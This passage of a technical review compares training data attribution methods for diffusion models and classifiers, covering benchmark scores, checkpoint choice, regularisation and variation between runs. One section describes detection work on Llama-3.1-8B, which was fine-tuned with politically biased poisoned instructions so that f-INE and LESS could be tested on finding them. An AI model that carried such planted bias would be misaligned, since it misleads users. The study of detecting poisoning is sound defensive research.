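Zheng and colleagues report each LDS with a margin, such as 23.59 ± 0.46 for TRAK on CIFAR-2 validation images with 100 timesteps. Like Park and colleagues' intervals, the margin comes from resampling the subsets, so it doesn't include the variation from retraining the attributed model.

Another experiment in the paper, which computed attribution scores from a model trained on a random half of the data, gives a rough idea of how much a different model can matter. On the same CIFAR-2 images, TRAK rose from 23.59 to 25.52 and D-TRAK fell from 33.74 to 32.26, which reduced D-TRAK's lead from 10.15 points to 6.74. Each change is about four times the reported error margin. Halving the data may account for part of each change, so the experiment isn't a clean measure of run-to-run variation. Still, it shows that the published error margins are not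 a reliable guide to how far the gap could move with another model.

Averaging over several such models changed the result on ArtBench-2 even more. All the scores below use 100 timesteps.

| Attributed models | Queries | TRAK | D-TRAK | D-TRAK's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, trained on all the data | Validation | 27.28 | 32.38 | 5.10 |
| One, trained on half | Validation | 28.20 | 31.99 | 3.79 |
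| Eight, each trained on half | Validation | 33.91 | 34.24 | 0.33 |
| One, trained on all the data | Generated | 20.02 | 26.53 | 6.51 |
| One, trained on half | Generated | 21.32 | 25.68 | 4.36 |
| Eight, each trained on half | Generated | 26.50 | 27.20 | 0.70 |

Going from one half-data model to eight adds 5.7 points to TRAK's score on validation images and 2.3 to D-TRAK's. This suggests that TRAK's attributions are noisier than D-TRAK's on this dataset, so its score benefits more from best-checkpoint reporting. Noise doesn't explain the whole gap. With eight models, D-TRAK still leads by 6.8 points on CIFAR-2 validation images, and on ArtBench-2 it leads by 13.6 points when both methods use only 10 timesteps.

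### Diffusion Attribution Score also peaks at the end

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, argue that TRAK and D-TRAK do poorly because they reduce a change in the model to a change in a single number. Suppose a model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat. If someone removes all the cats and retrains, the same seed will probably produce a dog, yet the loss on the two images may be the same. Their method, the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), instead estimates how far the noise prediction itself would move if training example i were missing:

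DAS(i) ≈ average of ‖ε_θ − ε_θ∖i‖²

Here θ∖i stands for the parameters after retraining without i. To avoid retraining, the method approximates θ∖i with a formula similar to TRAK's.

DAS scored higher than D-TRAK on every dataset. On CIFAR-2 validation images with 10 timesteps, it scored 33.90 to D-TRAK's 26.79. On generated ArtBench-2 images with 100 timesteps, it scored 32.31 to D-TRAK's 26.53.

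Lin and colleagues compared checkpoints for DAS only on CIFAR-2, where the last one gave the highest LDS. They suggest that the later stages of training reflect the influence of the data most accurately, and they also defend using the final checkpoint for the same reasons of compute and access. TRAK's earlier peak on the same dataset is evidence against such a general explanation, because it shows that the best epoch depends on the attribution method as well as the model.

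Their tables give TRAK and D-TRAK the same scores as the earlier paper, to the second decimal, so TRAK again appears below its best. Lin and colleagues say they trained one model per subset on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, while Zheng and colleagues say they trained three on every dataset. If the DAS scores on those two datasets do come from single models, they aren't exactly comparable with the baseline scores. The extra retraining noise would tend to lower the LDS of DAS, so its true lead might be larger than the published one.

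### One checkpoint can dominate Diffusion-TracIn

*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* shows how TracIn can be vulnerable to a single bad checkpoint even though it adds up contributions from several. At each checkpoint, the paper's method, Diffusion-TracIn, multiplies the query's gradient, averaged over many timesteps, by a training image's gradient at the one timestep that the training run happened to draw for that image.

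Some timesteps produce much larger gradients than others. An image paired with one of these timesteps at a saved checkpoint can get a strongly positive or negative score for almost every query. Training samples timesteps at random, so a different seed would produce these extreme scores for different images.

To test how much the timestep draw matters, the researchers picked 500 training images whose scores for a query were close to zero in a model trained on 10,000 paintings. They then recomputed each score with the timestep that gave that image its largest gradient. Ranked by the size of their scores, the images moved up 4,287 places on average. In another case, such a timestep was drawn for an image at checkpoint 80, and the image then ranked near the top for queries that looked nothing like it. The researchers found that one such checkpoint can outweigh all the earlier ones in the sum.

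Their remedy, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides each gradient by its length. They ran both methods on 16 queries, took the top ten images for each, and measured what share of all these images were distinct. Diffusion-ReTrac raised the share from 31% to 96% on CelebA and from 29% to 81% on ArtBench-2. The same few images no longer dominate, but this doesn't show that the new ones are correct, since choosing images at random would also produce almost no repeats.

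In a more informative test, where the answers were known, the researchers trained a model on 5,000 pictures of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. For aeroplane queries, the share of aeroplanes among the top 200 images was 84% with Diffusion-TracIn and 95% with Diffusion-ReTrac. A random choice would score 96%, so renormalisation removed an error here but did no better than chance. For zero queries, a random choice would score only 4%, and both methods succeeded.

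Renormalisation has the disadvantage of discarding real differences between images along with the accidental ones, and it is unclear whether it raises the LDS. Zheng and colleagues tested GAS, a version of TracIn that normalises gradients, and found that it scored about the same as TracIn (5.78 for GAS and 6.26 for TracIn on CIFAR-2 validation images with 10 timesteps). But they used evenly spaced timesteps for every image, so their results were not affected by the random draw that Diffusion-ReTrac corrects for.

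### NDA needs no checkpoint but still needs tuning

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, avoid the choice of checkpoint altogether. Their method, NDA, never uses the generator. It adds noise to the query image and compares small patches of it with patches of the training images. For a noisy query patch x and a training patch u, the weight is proportional to

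exp(−‖x − √ᾱ u‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)))

where ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The weights over all training patches add up to 1. They come from the formula for an ideal noise predictor that looks only at small regions of an image. For each query patch, NDA adds up the weights of the 100 best-matching patches in a training image. It then sums over the query and averages over five timesteps to get the image's attribution score.

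Like BM25, NDA gives the same attribution scores at every checkpoint, but its LDS still depends on the retrained models.

The results table lists TRAK and D-TRAK at the scores that Zheng and colleagues obtained with 10 timesteps, without mentioning the number of timesteps. The choice decides how NDA compares with TRAK:

| Queries | NDA | TRAK, 10 timesteps | TRAK, 100 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
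| CIFAR-2, validation | 24.88 | 11.42 | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-2, generated | 15.91 | 5.78 | 15.87 |
| CIFAR-10, validation | 11.81 | 2.93 | 13.62 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 7.41 | 2.20 | 10.33 |
| CelebA, validation | 16.89 | 11.28 | 20.02 |
| CelebA, generated | 13.92 | 7.02 | 14.71 |

NDA clearly beats TRAK in all six rows when TRAK uses 10 timesteps. With 100 timesteps, TRAK is ahead in four rows and almost level in one, even though it still uses the final checkpoint rather than its best epoch. The gap between NDA and D-TRAK also grows, from 5.9 to 11.8 points on CelebA validation images. Zhao and colleagues conclude that NDA closely matches gradient-based methods, but this holds only with 10 timesteps. They also leave DAS out of the table, although they cite it. Their main comparison is with other methods that don't need the model, and NDA's large lead over those doesn't depend on how many timesteps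 the gradient methods use.

NDA has no checkpoint to tune, but it has several other settings. Zhao and colleagues tried patch sizes from 3 to 21 pixels at different timesteps, and also varied the number of patches, the range of timesteps and the balance between two image resolutions. They chose the settings by LDS on validation images and used them unchanged on generated images, so the results on generated images are more trustworthy than those on validation images. This procedure is also stricter than the one used for TRAK and D-TRAK, whose published scores use the λ that scored best on the benchmark.

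The split may still be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues describe only one set of retrained models per dataset, with 64 subsets and three seeds per subset, and they apparently used it for both validation and generated images. Settings that happened to fit those models' random errors on validation images may therefore also fit their random errors on generated images.

We can use a simple model to estimate how much of the selection inflation on validation images could carry over to generated images. Suppose the settings are equally good on average, and their scores fluctuate independently with the same standard deviation. Suppose also that a share ρ of the variance comes from the retrained models and affects both kinds of image equally, while the rest comes from the particular images. Then a share ρ of the inflation carries over. With ten settings, a standard deviation of 0.5 points and ρ = 0.6,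 the inflation would be 0.77 points on validation images and 0.46 on generated ones.

Much of what the tuning found is probably real, because the best patch size grew with the noise level on both CIFAR-2 and CelebA, which have separate retrained models. An error of half a point would hardly matter for NDA's 10.5-point lead over the next-best model-free method on generated CIFAR-2 images, but it would matter for the comparison with TRAK at 100 timesteps, where NDA and TRAK differ by 0.04 points on the same images. Zhao and colleagues could check this by splitting the subsets as well, using 32 to choose the settings and 32 to compute the final LDS, although fewer subsets would make the LDS noisier.

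## Training epoch as an unreported setting

The diffusion papers name the checkpoint they use and defend the choice. Researchers in other areas tend to take the checkpoint for granted, because the theory behind most methods refers to a fully trained model. Wang and colleagues call the training epoch of the attributed checkpoint an implicit hyperparameter, meaning that it affects the result but few people treat it as a hyperparameter. They included it in a large sweep over the settings of common attribution methods.

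### How the sweep worked

The sweep covered TRAK, TracIn, LoGra and three ways of computing influence functions. LoGra, a relative of influence functions, projects gradients to fewer dimensions so that it can handle large language models. The first influence-function variant inverts the Hessian directly, which took so much memory that the researchers applied it only to the network's last layer. The other two, conjugate gradient (CG) and LiSSA, iteratively approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

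The researchers used a small fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST), the image classifier ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). In each experiment they varied one or two settings over a grid and left the others at the original papers' defaults. They computed every LDS from 50 retrained models.

| Method | Default regularisation λ | Default checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
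| TRAK, ten models | 0 | Epoch 50 (epoch 3 for GPT-2) |
| LoGra | 0.001 | Epoch 3 |
| Influence functions, direct inverse | 0.00001 | Epoch 50 |
| Influence functions, CG | 0.01 | Epoch 50 |
| Influence functions, LiSSA | 0.001 | Epoch 50 |
| TracIn | None | Last ten checkpoints |

The searches covered values around these defaults. Wang and colleagues present the results as curves and give few numbers, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

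### Later checkpoints can score worse

For most methods, the training epoch was among the settings that most affected results. Epoch 5, a tenth of the usual default, was the best choice on MNIST but gave a poor LDS on CIFAR-2. A later checkpoint could also have a lower LDS than an earlier one.

The best epoch differs between tasks, perhaps because a small network learns to recognize digits in far fewer passes through the data than ResNet-9 needs for photographs. A rule based on training progress, such as taking the checkpoint where the training loss has fallen by a given share, might transfer better between tasks than a fixed epoch number. The sweep did not include such a rule.

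The decline late in training is harder to explain. Influence functions assume that training has converged, so they should work better as the model approaches convergence. Wang and colleagues call the decline counter-intuitive and leave its cause an open question.

One possible cause is that a well-trained model has little left to learn from most examples. For a classifier, the gradient of the loss on a training example is the gradient of the model's output multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct answer. TRAK contains the same factor. Two training images with equally large output gradients might have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 early in training, which gives the second image twice the weight of the first. Later, the probabilities might be 0.9999 and 0.99, which gives the second image 100 times the weight. The scores would then depend mostly on the few examples that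 the model fits least well, and these may differ between training runs. This would fit the advice of Garima and colleagues against relying on converged checkpoints, but it is a guess.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies attribution for people who can't get the trained model or can't afford to train one. It tested an even earlier checkpoint, the original GPT-2 before any fine-tuning on WikiText-2. TRAK scores computed from this model had an LDS of 0.182, against 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model, even though the LDS measured how well the scores predicted the outputs of fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradients already show which examples would lower the loss before the model has trained on them.

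The difference of 0.021 is too small to show that fine-tuning makes attribution worse. Another experiment in the same paper gives an LDS of 0.169 for TRAK on fine-tuned GPT-2, which differs by 0.008 from the other result for what seems to be the same setup. That is more than a third of the 0.021 difference. It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning brought no clear improvement.

### Why tuning one setting at a time can mislead

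Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS could fall when its random projection kept more dimensions, even though this loses less information and should raise the LDS. Wang and colleagues traced the fall to a lack of regularisation. TRAK did badly with 8,192 dimensions and little regularisation, but once they tuned the regularisation strength λ, more dimensions gave a better LDS.

TRAK inverts the matrix ΦᵀΦ, which has one row and one column per dimension but is computed only from the training examples. The CIFAR-2 benchmark has 5,000 training images, according to Zhang and colleagues. With 8,192 dimensions, at least 3,192 directions contain no information, so the matrix has no inverse. Even with fewer dimensions than examples, some directions contain so little information that inverting the matrix greatly amplifies their noise. Adding λ to the diagonal limits this amplification.

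Invented numbers show how this can change a ranking:

| Projection dimensions | LDS with λ = 0 | LDS with tuned λ |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 8,192 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Suppose a researcher starts with 512 dimensions and λ = 0 and tunes one setting at a time. She first tries 8,192 dimensions, sees the LDS drop to 0.10 and goes back to 512. She then tunes λ and reaches an LDS of 0.24. If a competing method scores 0.27, she ranks TRAK below it, although TRAK could have reached 0.30.

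A search over all combinations would find the better result, but it also makes a high score by luck more likely. Five values each of λ, projection dimension and epoch make 125 combinations. If their scores fluctuated independently, the expected maximum would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for five values of one setting. Correlated scores would reduce both figures, but methods would still need equal tuning budgets.

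### Choosing regularisation without retraining

Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS for influence functions computed with CG. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose λ without retraining models.

They began by asking when a slightly larger λ would raise the LDS. Rank correlations have no useful derivative, so they replaced the LDS with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation over all possible subsets of a given size. They also replaced the Hessian with F, the average over training examples of ∇L∇Lᵀ. Under some technical assumptions, they proved that the correlation at first rises as λ increases from zero. They also derived a condition that guarantees it is still rising: a certain quantity must exceed the indicator

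ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃), with t_k = gᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F g

Here g is the gradient of the model's output on a query. The indicator lies between 0 and 1 and can be computed from the model under study alone. The quantity on the other side of the condition requires retrained models, so the practical rule leaves it out. The user computes ξ for several candidate values of λ, averages it over a set of test examples and chooses the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

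A made-up model with two directions in parameter space illustrates this effect. F is 1 in the strong direction and 0.01 in the weak one, and the query's squared gradient is proportional to F in each direction. Regularisation multiplies each direction's contribution to the influence score by F/(F + λ), given here in per cent.

| λ | Strong direction keeps | Weak direction keeps | Indicator ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
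| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 0.34 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.96 |

The rule gives λ = 0.02. This damps the weak direction, whose small F would otherwise amplify noise, and leaves the strong direction almost unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on influence functions and TRAK in six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer trained on piano music. The resulting λ generally gave a much higher LDS than λ = 0, and often came close to the best value. They also tested the simpler approach of setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues of F, but no single quantile worked well in every setting.

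Wang and colleagues adopted the threshold of 0.5 without proof, because it worked in the settings they tested, so those tests slightly favour the rule. But thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, so the result probably depends little on the choice of 0.5.

### The rule does not choose an epoch

The indicator compares values of λ at a single checkpoint, so it does not help choose between epochs. A suitable λ at epoch 5 and a suitable λ at epoch 50 would both give an indicator near 0.5. The derivation also assumes that the training gradients sum to zero, as they do at a minimum of the loss, an assumption that is least accurate early in training.

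The rule could still make a comparison of epochs fairer. Suppose the loss gradients in the two-direction example shrink to a tenth of their size between epoch 5 and epoch 50. F is made of squared gradients, so it shrinks to a hundredth of its size. If λ stays at 0.02, the strong direction keeps only 33% of its contribution and the weak one 0.5%. A lower LDS at epoch 50 could then mean either that the checkpoint is worse or that λ is too large for it. Reapplying the rule at epoch 50 would give λ = 0.0002 and restore the original balance. An overly large λ might explain part of the decline for influence functions, but not for TRAK at its default of λ = 0.

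In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow the effect of a single training step through the rest of the run. They retrained models with a given example left out of that step and compared the actual change in the loss with the predicted change. The error grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. Even for a version of the method that accounts for the optimiser, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes on MNIST with the small network was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.21 at 0.001.

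They also derived an estimate of the error that a user can compute during the original run. Its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 in four tests. The same analysis helps users who select training data during a run decide how many steps ahead to predict an example's effect. Of the four horizons they tried on MNIST, the best was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001. The analysis helps users judge how far to trust a prediction within one run, but it doesn't identify the best checkpoint for influence functions or TRAK.

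*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) gives a rule for choosing checkpoints for a variant of TracIn. Its system, FG-Trac, saves three checkpoints at which validation loss has dropped substantially. Anyone who controls the training run can apply this rule, and it adapts to how fast the model learns. However, FG-Trac adds up results from several checkpoints, so a method that uses only one would still need a way to choose among them. No published rule appears to solve that problem for influence functions or TRAK.

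### "TracIn" can mean several methods

Researchers often include TracIn as a baseline, but they sum over different checkpoints:

| Source | Checkpoints used for TracIn |
|---|---|
| Garima and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Every 30th of 270 epochs, nine in all |
| Garima and colleagues, ImageNet | Epochs 30, 60 and 90 |
| Wang and colleagues | The last ten |
| Zhang and colleagues | The final one only |
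| *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* | Three, after large drops in validation loss |

These choices lead to substantially different methods. The last ten checkpoints cover all of a ten-epoch run, but only epochs 41 to 50 of a 50-epoch run, when the model may already have learned most of what it will learn. With only the final checkpoint, TracIn becomes Grad-Dot, so a low LDS for "TracIn" computed this way is weak evidence about the version with several checkpoints that Garima and colleagues recommend.

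Even closely related papers choose checkpoints differently. The sweep and the limited-access paper share three authors, came out in the same year, and used retrained models from the same library, but they differ in whether they use ten checkpoints for TracIn or one. For TRAK on CIFAR-2, the sweep defaults to epoch 50, while Zhang and colleagues use epoch 20. Zhang and colleagues list these choices in an appendix, where they describe the training epoch as an implicit hyperparameter.

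An epoch number may also be ambiguous without the total number of epochs. The classifiers in the limited-access paper trained for 20 epochs, so epoch 20 was the end of the run. A checkpoint from epoch 20 of a 50-epoch run could be quite different, for example if the learning rate falls on a schedule set by the run's length. Readers need both numbers to reproduce the result.

Another problem with choosing TracIn's checkpoints by LDS is that those with the highest LDS may not best explain the run under study. Zhang and colleagues point out that TracIn is meant to explain one particular training run, whereas the LDS tests predictions about models from many runs. They call for measures that test attributions for an individual trained model.

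## Influence scores across training runs that differ only by chance

A method that explains one training run can give different scores for another run on the same data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tested how small a difference between runs is enough to change the scores. They trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, swapping only the positions of the first two images of one class between runs, so that one of them came early in the first run and later in the second.

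They also ran a broader test with several random seeds. For each run, they collected the set of training examples that a method selected as influential. The overlap of two sets A and B is the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Their consistency score is the average overlap over all pairs of runs, which is 1 if every run selects the same examples.

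Panda and colleagues report these results, including those for their own method, f-INE:

| Method | Score of the image, seen early | Score of the image, seen later | Consistency over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 8.65 | 3.42 | 0.567 |
| TracIn | 9.86 | 3.87 | 0.564 |
| TRAK | 6.04 | 3.52 | 0.736 |
| f-INE | 2.76 | 2.44 | 0.938 |

The image's score fell by about 60% under influence functions and TracIn, 42% under TRAK and 12% under f-INE. For sets of equal size, a consistency of 0.564 means that two runs share about 72% of the selected examples, and 0.938 means about 97%.

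A consistent method isn't necessarily accurate. BM25 would score a perfect 1 for consistency because it doesn't use the trained model at all. In another MNIST test, Panda and colleagues gave 20% of the images wrong labels and used each method to find them. TracIn, the least consistent of the four methods, did practically as well as f-INE. TRAK, the second most consistent, did worst. A method's benchmark score can stay the same across runs even if it finds different mislabelled images each time, as long as it finds about the same number.

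### Earlier findings of fragility

Researchers had doubts about influence functions in deep networks before f-INE. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence predictions with the results of actual retraining. For a tiny network trained on flower measurements, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell as networks became wider or deeper. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, they found that even the leave-one-out reference could be noisy.

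K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured the variation between runs directly. They trained small classifiers on 1,000 images of zeros and ones, changed one random choice at a time and compared the scores from each pair of runs:

| Method | Rank correlation, new initialisation | Rank correlation, new data order | Overlap of the top tenth, new data order |
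|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 | 79% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 0.77 | 82% |

Leave-one-out retraining was the accepted reference for judging other methods, but its results hardly agreed from one run to the next. TracIn's full ranking was stable, but about a fifth of the training examples in its top tenth changed with the data order. K and Søgaard proposed averaging scores over several runs and testing methods by whether they find deliberately poisoned training data. TracIn with averaged scores did best in that test. Grad-Dot was among the methods least sensitive to differences between runs in their comparison, but also among the worst at finding the poisoned data.

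Later results are less discouraging. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) found much more stable scores for self-influence, which is an example's influence on the model's loss on that same example. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) questioned how researchers had validated influence functions. For language-model pretraining, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the contributions of whole domains of text followed broadly the same course across seeds, though totals for large groups can be stable even when the scores of their members are not.

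### How f-INE defines influence

f-INE compares the effect of deleting an example with the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose a researcher trains many models with an example S and many without it, and records each model's loss on the query. A colleague then sees the loss of one model and guesses whether its training data included S. If the two groups of losses hardly overlap, he will usually be right, and S is influential. If they overlap almost completely, he can only guess, and deleting S would make no noticeable difference.

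The colleague can make two kinds of error. Let α be the share of models trained with S that he takes for models trained without it, and β the share of models trained without S that he takes for models trained with it. If the losses in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. If both error rates are 50%, μ is 0. Error rates of 31% give a μ of about 1, and error rates of 5% give about 3.3. This μ is the attribution score, and its sign shows the direction of the effect.

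The bell curves come from a limit theorem. Training consists of many similar small steps, each of which gives a little evidence about whether S was in the data. Panda and colleagues adapt a proof from differential privacy, the study of how much a published result reveals about one person's data. They show that the combined evidence from many such steps approaches the bell-curve case, much as the sum of many small random quantities approaches a normal distribution.

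Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs for each example, so f-INE estimates it from the checkpoints of one run:

1. After each epoch, compute the gradient of the loss on the query.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples, add S, and record the average dot product of their gradients with the query's gradient.
3. Do the same for another random batch, without S.
4. Train a second model from a different initialisation and subtract its values from both records, to remove trends that any run would show.
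5. Compare the two records at every possible threshold, compute α, β and μ for each, and keep the μ that is furthest from zero.

### The poisoning test on Llama

Panda and colleagues then tried f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 subtly biased instructions about Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning dataset, did the same for abortion, and fine-tuned the model with three seeds. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion compared with a model trained on clean data. The queries were ten two-choice questions per topic.

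A comparison of f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, used 100 checkpoints from each run. For Biden, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned instructions, while the top fifth of LESS's contained 44%. The top fifth of a random ranking would contain 20% on average.

One poisoned instruction was to write a story about Biden's childhood. LESS scored it 0.04 and missed it, while f-INE scored it 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%. LESS averages gradient similarities over the checkpoints, and the averages with and without this instruction were nearly the same. f-INE found it because the distributions with and without it differed in their tails.

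f-INE's scores also varied less between the three seeds. Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each instruction's scores by the size of their mean, and the average of this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. But the ratio penalises methods whose scores are close to zero. A score of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.04 gives a ratio of 1, while a score of 2.64 with a standard deviation six times as large gives about 0.1. Comparing the rankings from different seeds would have been a fairer test. The recall result doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence for f-INE.

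### What one run leaves out

The single-run estimate differs from the definition because f-INE never trains a model without S. It leaves S out of the batches in step 3, but both models have trained on S throughout. The estimate therefore measures whether the gradients of S stand out during training, which may differ from the effect of deleting S and retraining.

For example, under the definition, the childhood story's μ of 2.64 would mean that someone could tell from a single model's loss whether the story had been in the training data, with error rates of only about 9%. That is hard to believe when 49 other instructions teach the same bias. f-INE's scores may rank examples well, but users shouldn't read them as the detectable effect of deleting an example.

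Successive checkpoints are also a poor substitute for separate runs. They show how gradients vary during one run, but not the quite different parameters that training could reach with a new seed. Panda and colleagues subtract the second model's values partly because successive steps are not independent. This removes shared trends, but neighbouring checkpoints remain similar. It also means the "single run" requires training two models.

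The last step, which keeps the largest μ over all thresholds, is another source of selection inflation. Suppose S has no influence and each record contains 100 values. At a threshold near the middle, 50 values of one record and 52 of the other might lie above it by chance, which gives a μ of 0.05. Near the top, the counts might be 1 and 3, which is also a difference of two values but gives a μ of 0.45. Taking the maximum therefore favours chance differences in the tails, where f-INE also found its evidence against the childhood story. Repeating the calculation with harmless examples in place of S would show how large a score can arise by chance.

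### Two examples with the same average effect

Even with unlimited retraining, there may be no single correct ranking of examples by influence. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful training examples, d1 and d2. Removing d1 always raises the model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing d2 raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the rest. Both removals raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average.

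Someone who trains only once will certainly gain from removing d1 but will probably see no change from removing d2. For someone who trains many models and keeps the best, d2 matters more. If the runs are otherwise identical, the probability that at least one of n runs benefits from removing d2 is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With ten runs, removing d2 improves the best model by an expected 0.65 points, compared with 0.1 points for removing d1. Unlike selection inflation, this gain is real, because the runs differ in their true accuracy and the user keeps the best model.

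The limit theorem of Panda and colleagues gives a clear order only for examples that behave less erratically than d2. They argue that it restores a single ranking because it reduces each example's influence to one number. But the theorem assumes that influence builds up from many steps that each contribute little. An example like d2, which makes a large difference in a few runs and none in the others, doesn't fit a pair of equally wide bell curves.

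### Attributing a training procedure

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes the variation between runs in the quantity to be estimated. A dataset and a training procedure determine a distribution of possible models, and each run draws one of them. The influence of an example is then the difference between the distributions of outputs from training with and without it.

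There are several ways to measure that difference. One can compare the means or the variances, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For d1 and d2, again assuming otherwise identical runs, the results in percentage points are:

| Measure | Removing d1 | Removing d2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
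| Standard deviation between runs after removal | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in a small regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. The second point had the largest Wasserstein influence. The standard LDS would overlook this effect because it compares average outputs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose versions of the LDS that use other measures. These versions need almost no extra computation once the retrained models exist.

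### Influence functions without a single lowest point

Their main theoretical result concerns influence functions, whose usual derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues start instead from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of giving an example slightly less weight through every step of a run. Let r be the resulting shift in the parameters per unit of weight removed. With a single parameter, and leaving out the randomness of the batches, each step changes r to

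r_new = (1 − ηh) · r + ηg

where η is the learning rate, h the curvature of the average loss and g the gradient of the loss on the example. The second term is the push that the example no longer gives. The first term shrinks the shift a little, because training keeps pulling the parameters back towards the minimum. With η = 0.1, h = 2 and g = 1, r goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and finally settles at 0.5, which is g/h. With many parameters, the limit is H⁻¹∇L(z), the same expression that appears in the influence function.

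This argument uses only the curvature around the minimum that the run reached. Another run may reach a different minimum, where the influence function has a different value. Computing it for several trained models and shifting each model's parameters accordingly gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would produce.

The proof doesn't need convexity, but the learning rate must fall towards zero in a suitable way, the run must settle at a local minimum quickly enough, and the example's gradient must have no component in directions where the loss is flat. Even then, the full shift may include a part along the flat directions. This part depends on the history of the run, and influence functions don't capture it. It hardly mattered in a test on a small regression problem, where the predictions of the two methods reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

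The theorem makes it less surprising that influence functions work in deep networks at all. It doesn't guarantee that a later checkpoint gives a better LDS, and Wang and colleagues found cases where a later checkpoint gave a worse one. Most training runs stop before they meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also describes the effect of a very small change in weight, while the LDS tests predictions about removing half the data.

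### Would fixing the seed solve the problem?

Retraining with the same seed after removing an example would avoid the randomness, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that small changes can grow during training until the model ends up with very different parameters. Removing one example can also shift later examples into different batches. Influence functions describe small shifts around the original minimum, so they can't predict such a large change.

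To compare the two approaches, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and removed the 5,000 images with the most harmful predicted effect on the validation loss. In one version, they chose the images separately for each seed, using only that seed's model. In the other, they averaged the predictions over all ten models. Retraining with the same seeds improved test accuracy in both versions, but by more on average with the averaged predictions.

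This supports averaging, but it doesn't show which target quantity influence functions estimate. The average of ten scores also contains less attribution noise than a single score, so it could have performed better even if influence functions predicted same-seed effects to some extent.

The same view may explain the poor results of leave-one-out retraining. Suppose removing an example changes the average output by 0.01, while outputs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimating that change with a standard error of 0.005, half its size, takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. In an experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, predicted and actual leave-one-out results were almost uncorrelated for individual models but clearly correlated when averaged over many seeds. This suggests that some earlier failures came from noise in the reference retraining results rather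 than from the attribution methods.

### Attributing one finished model

People who download a finished model usually want to explain that model, but they can't rerun its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three situations by what the user has. A user with the training algorithm can study the training procedure, and a user with saved checkpoints can study the course of one run. A user with only the final model can't find out how much an example contributed during training, but can measure how sensitive the final model is to that example.

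As a reference for this sensitivity, they propose further training. They start from the final parameters and continue training once on all the data and once without example i. The reference score is the difference in the output on the query, averaged over random seeds:

aᵢ = average over seeds of [output after further training without i − output after further training on all data]

Most models haven't fully converged, so further training changes them even when no examples are removed. Subtracting the second output corrects for this change. Averaging over seeds removes the effect of the random order of the examples. The final model stays fixed throughout.

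A model's sensitivity to a document can differ widely from the document's contribution. Suppose a model learned a fact from a single document early in training. A few more training steps without that document may not make the model forget the fact, so its sensitivity to the document can be low. But if the model were retrained from scratch without the document, it would not know the fact, so the document's contribution is high. The measured sensitivity also depends on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues leave the right length open.

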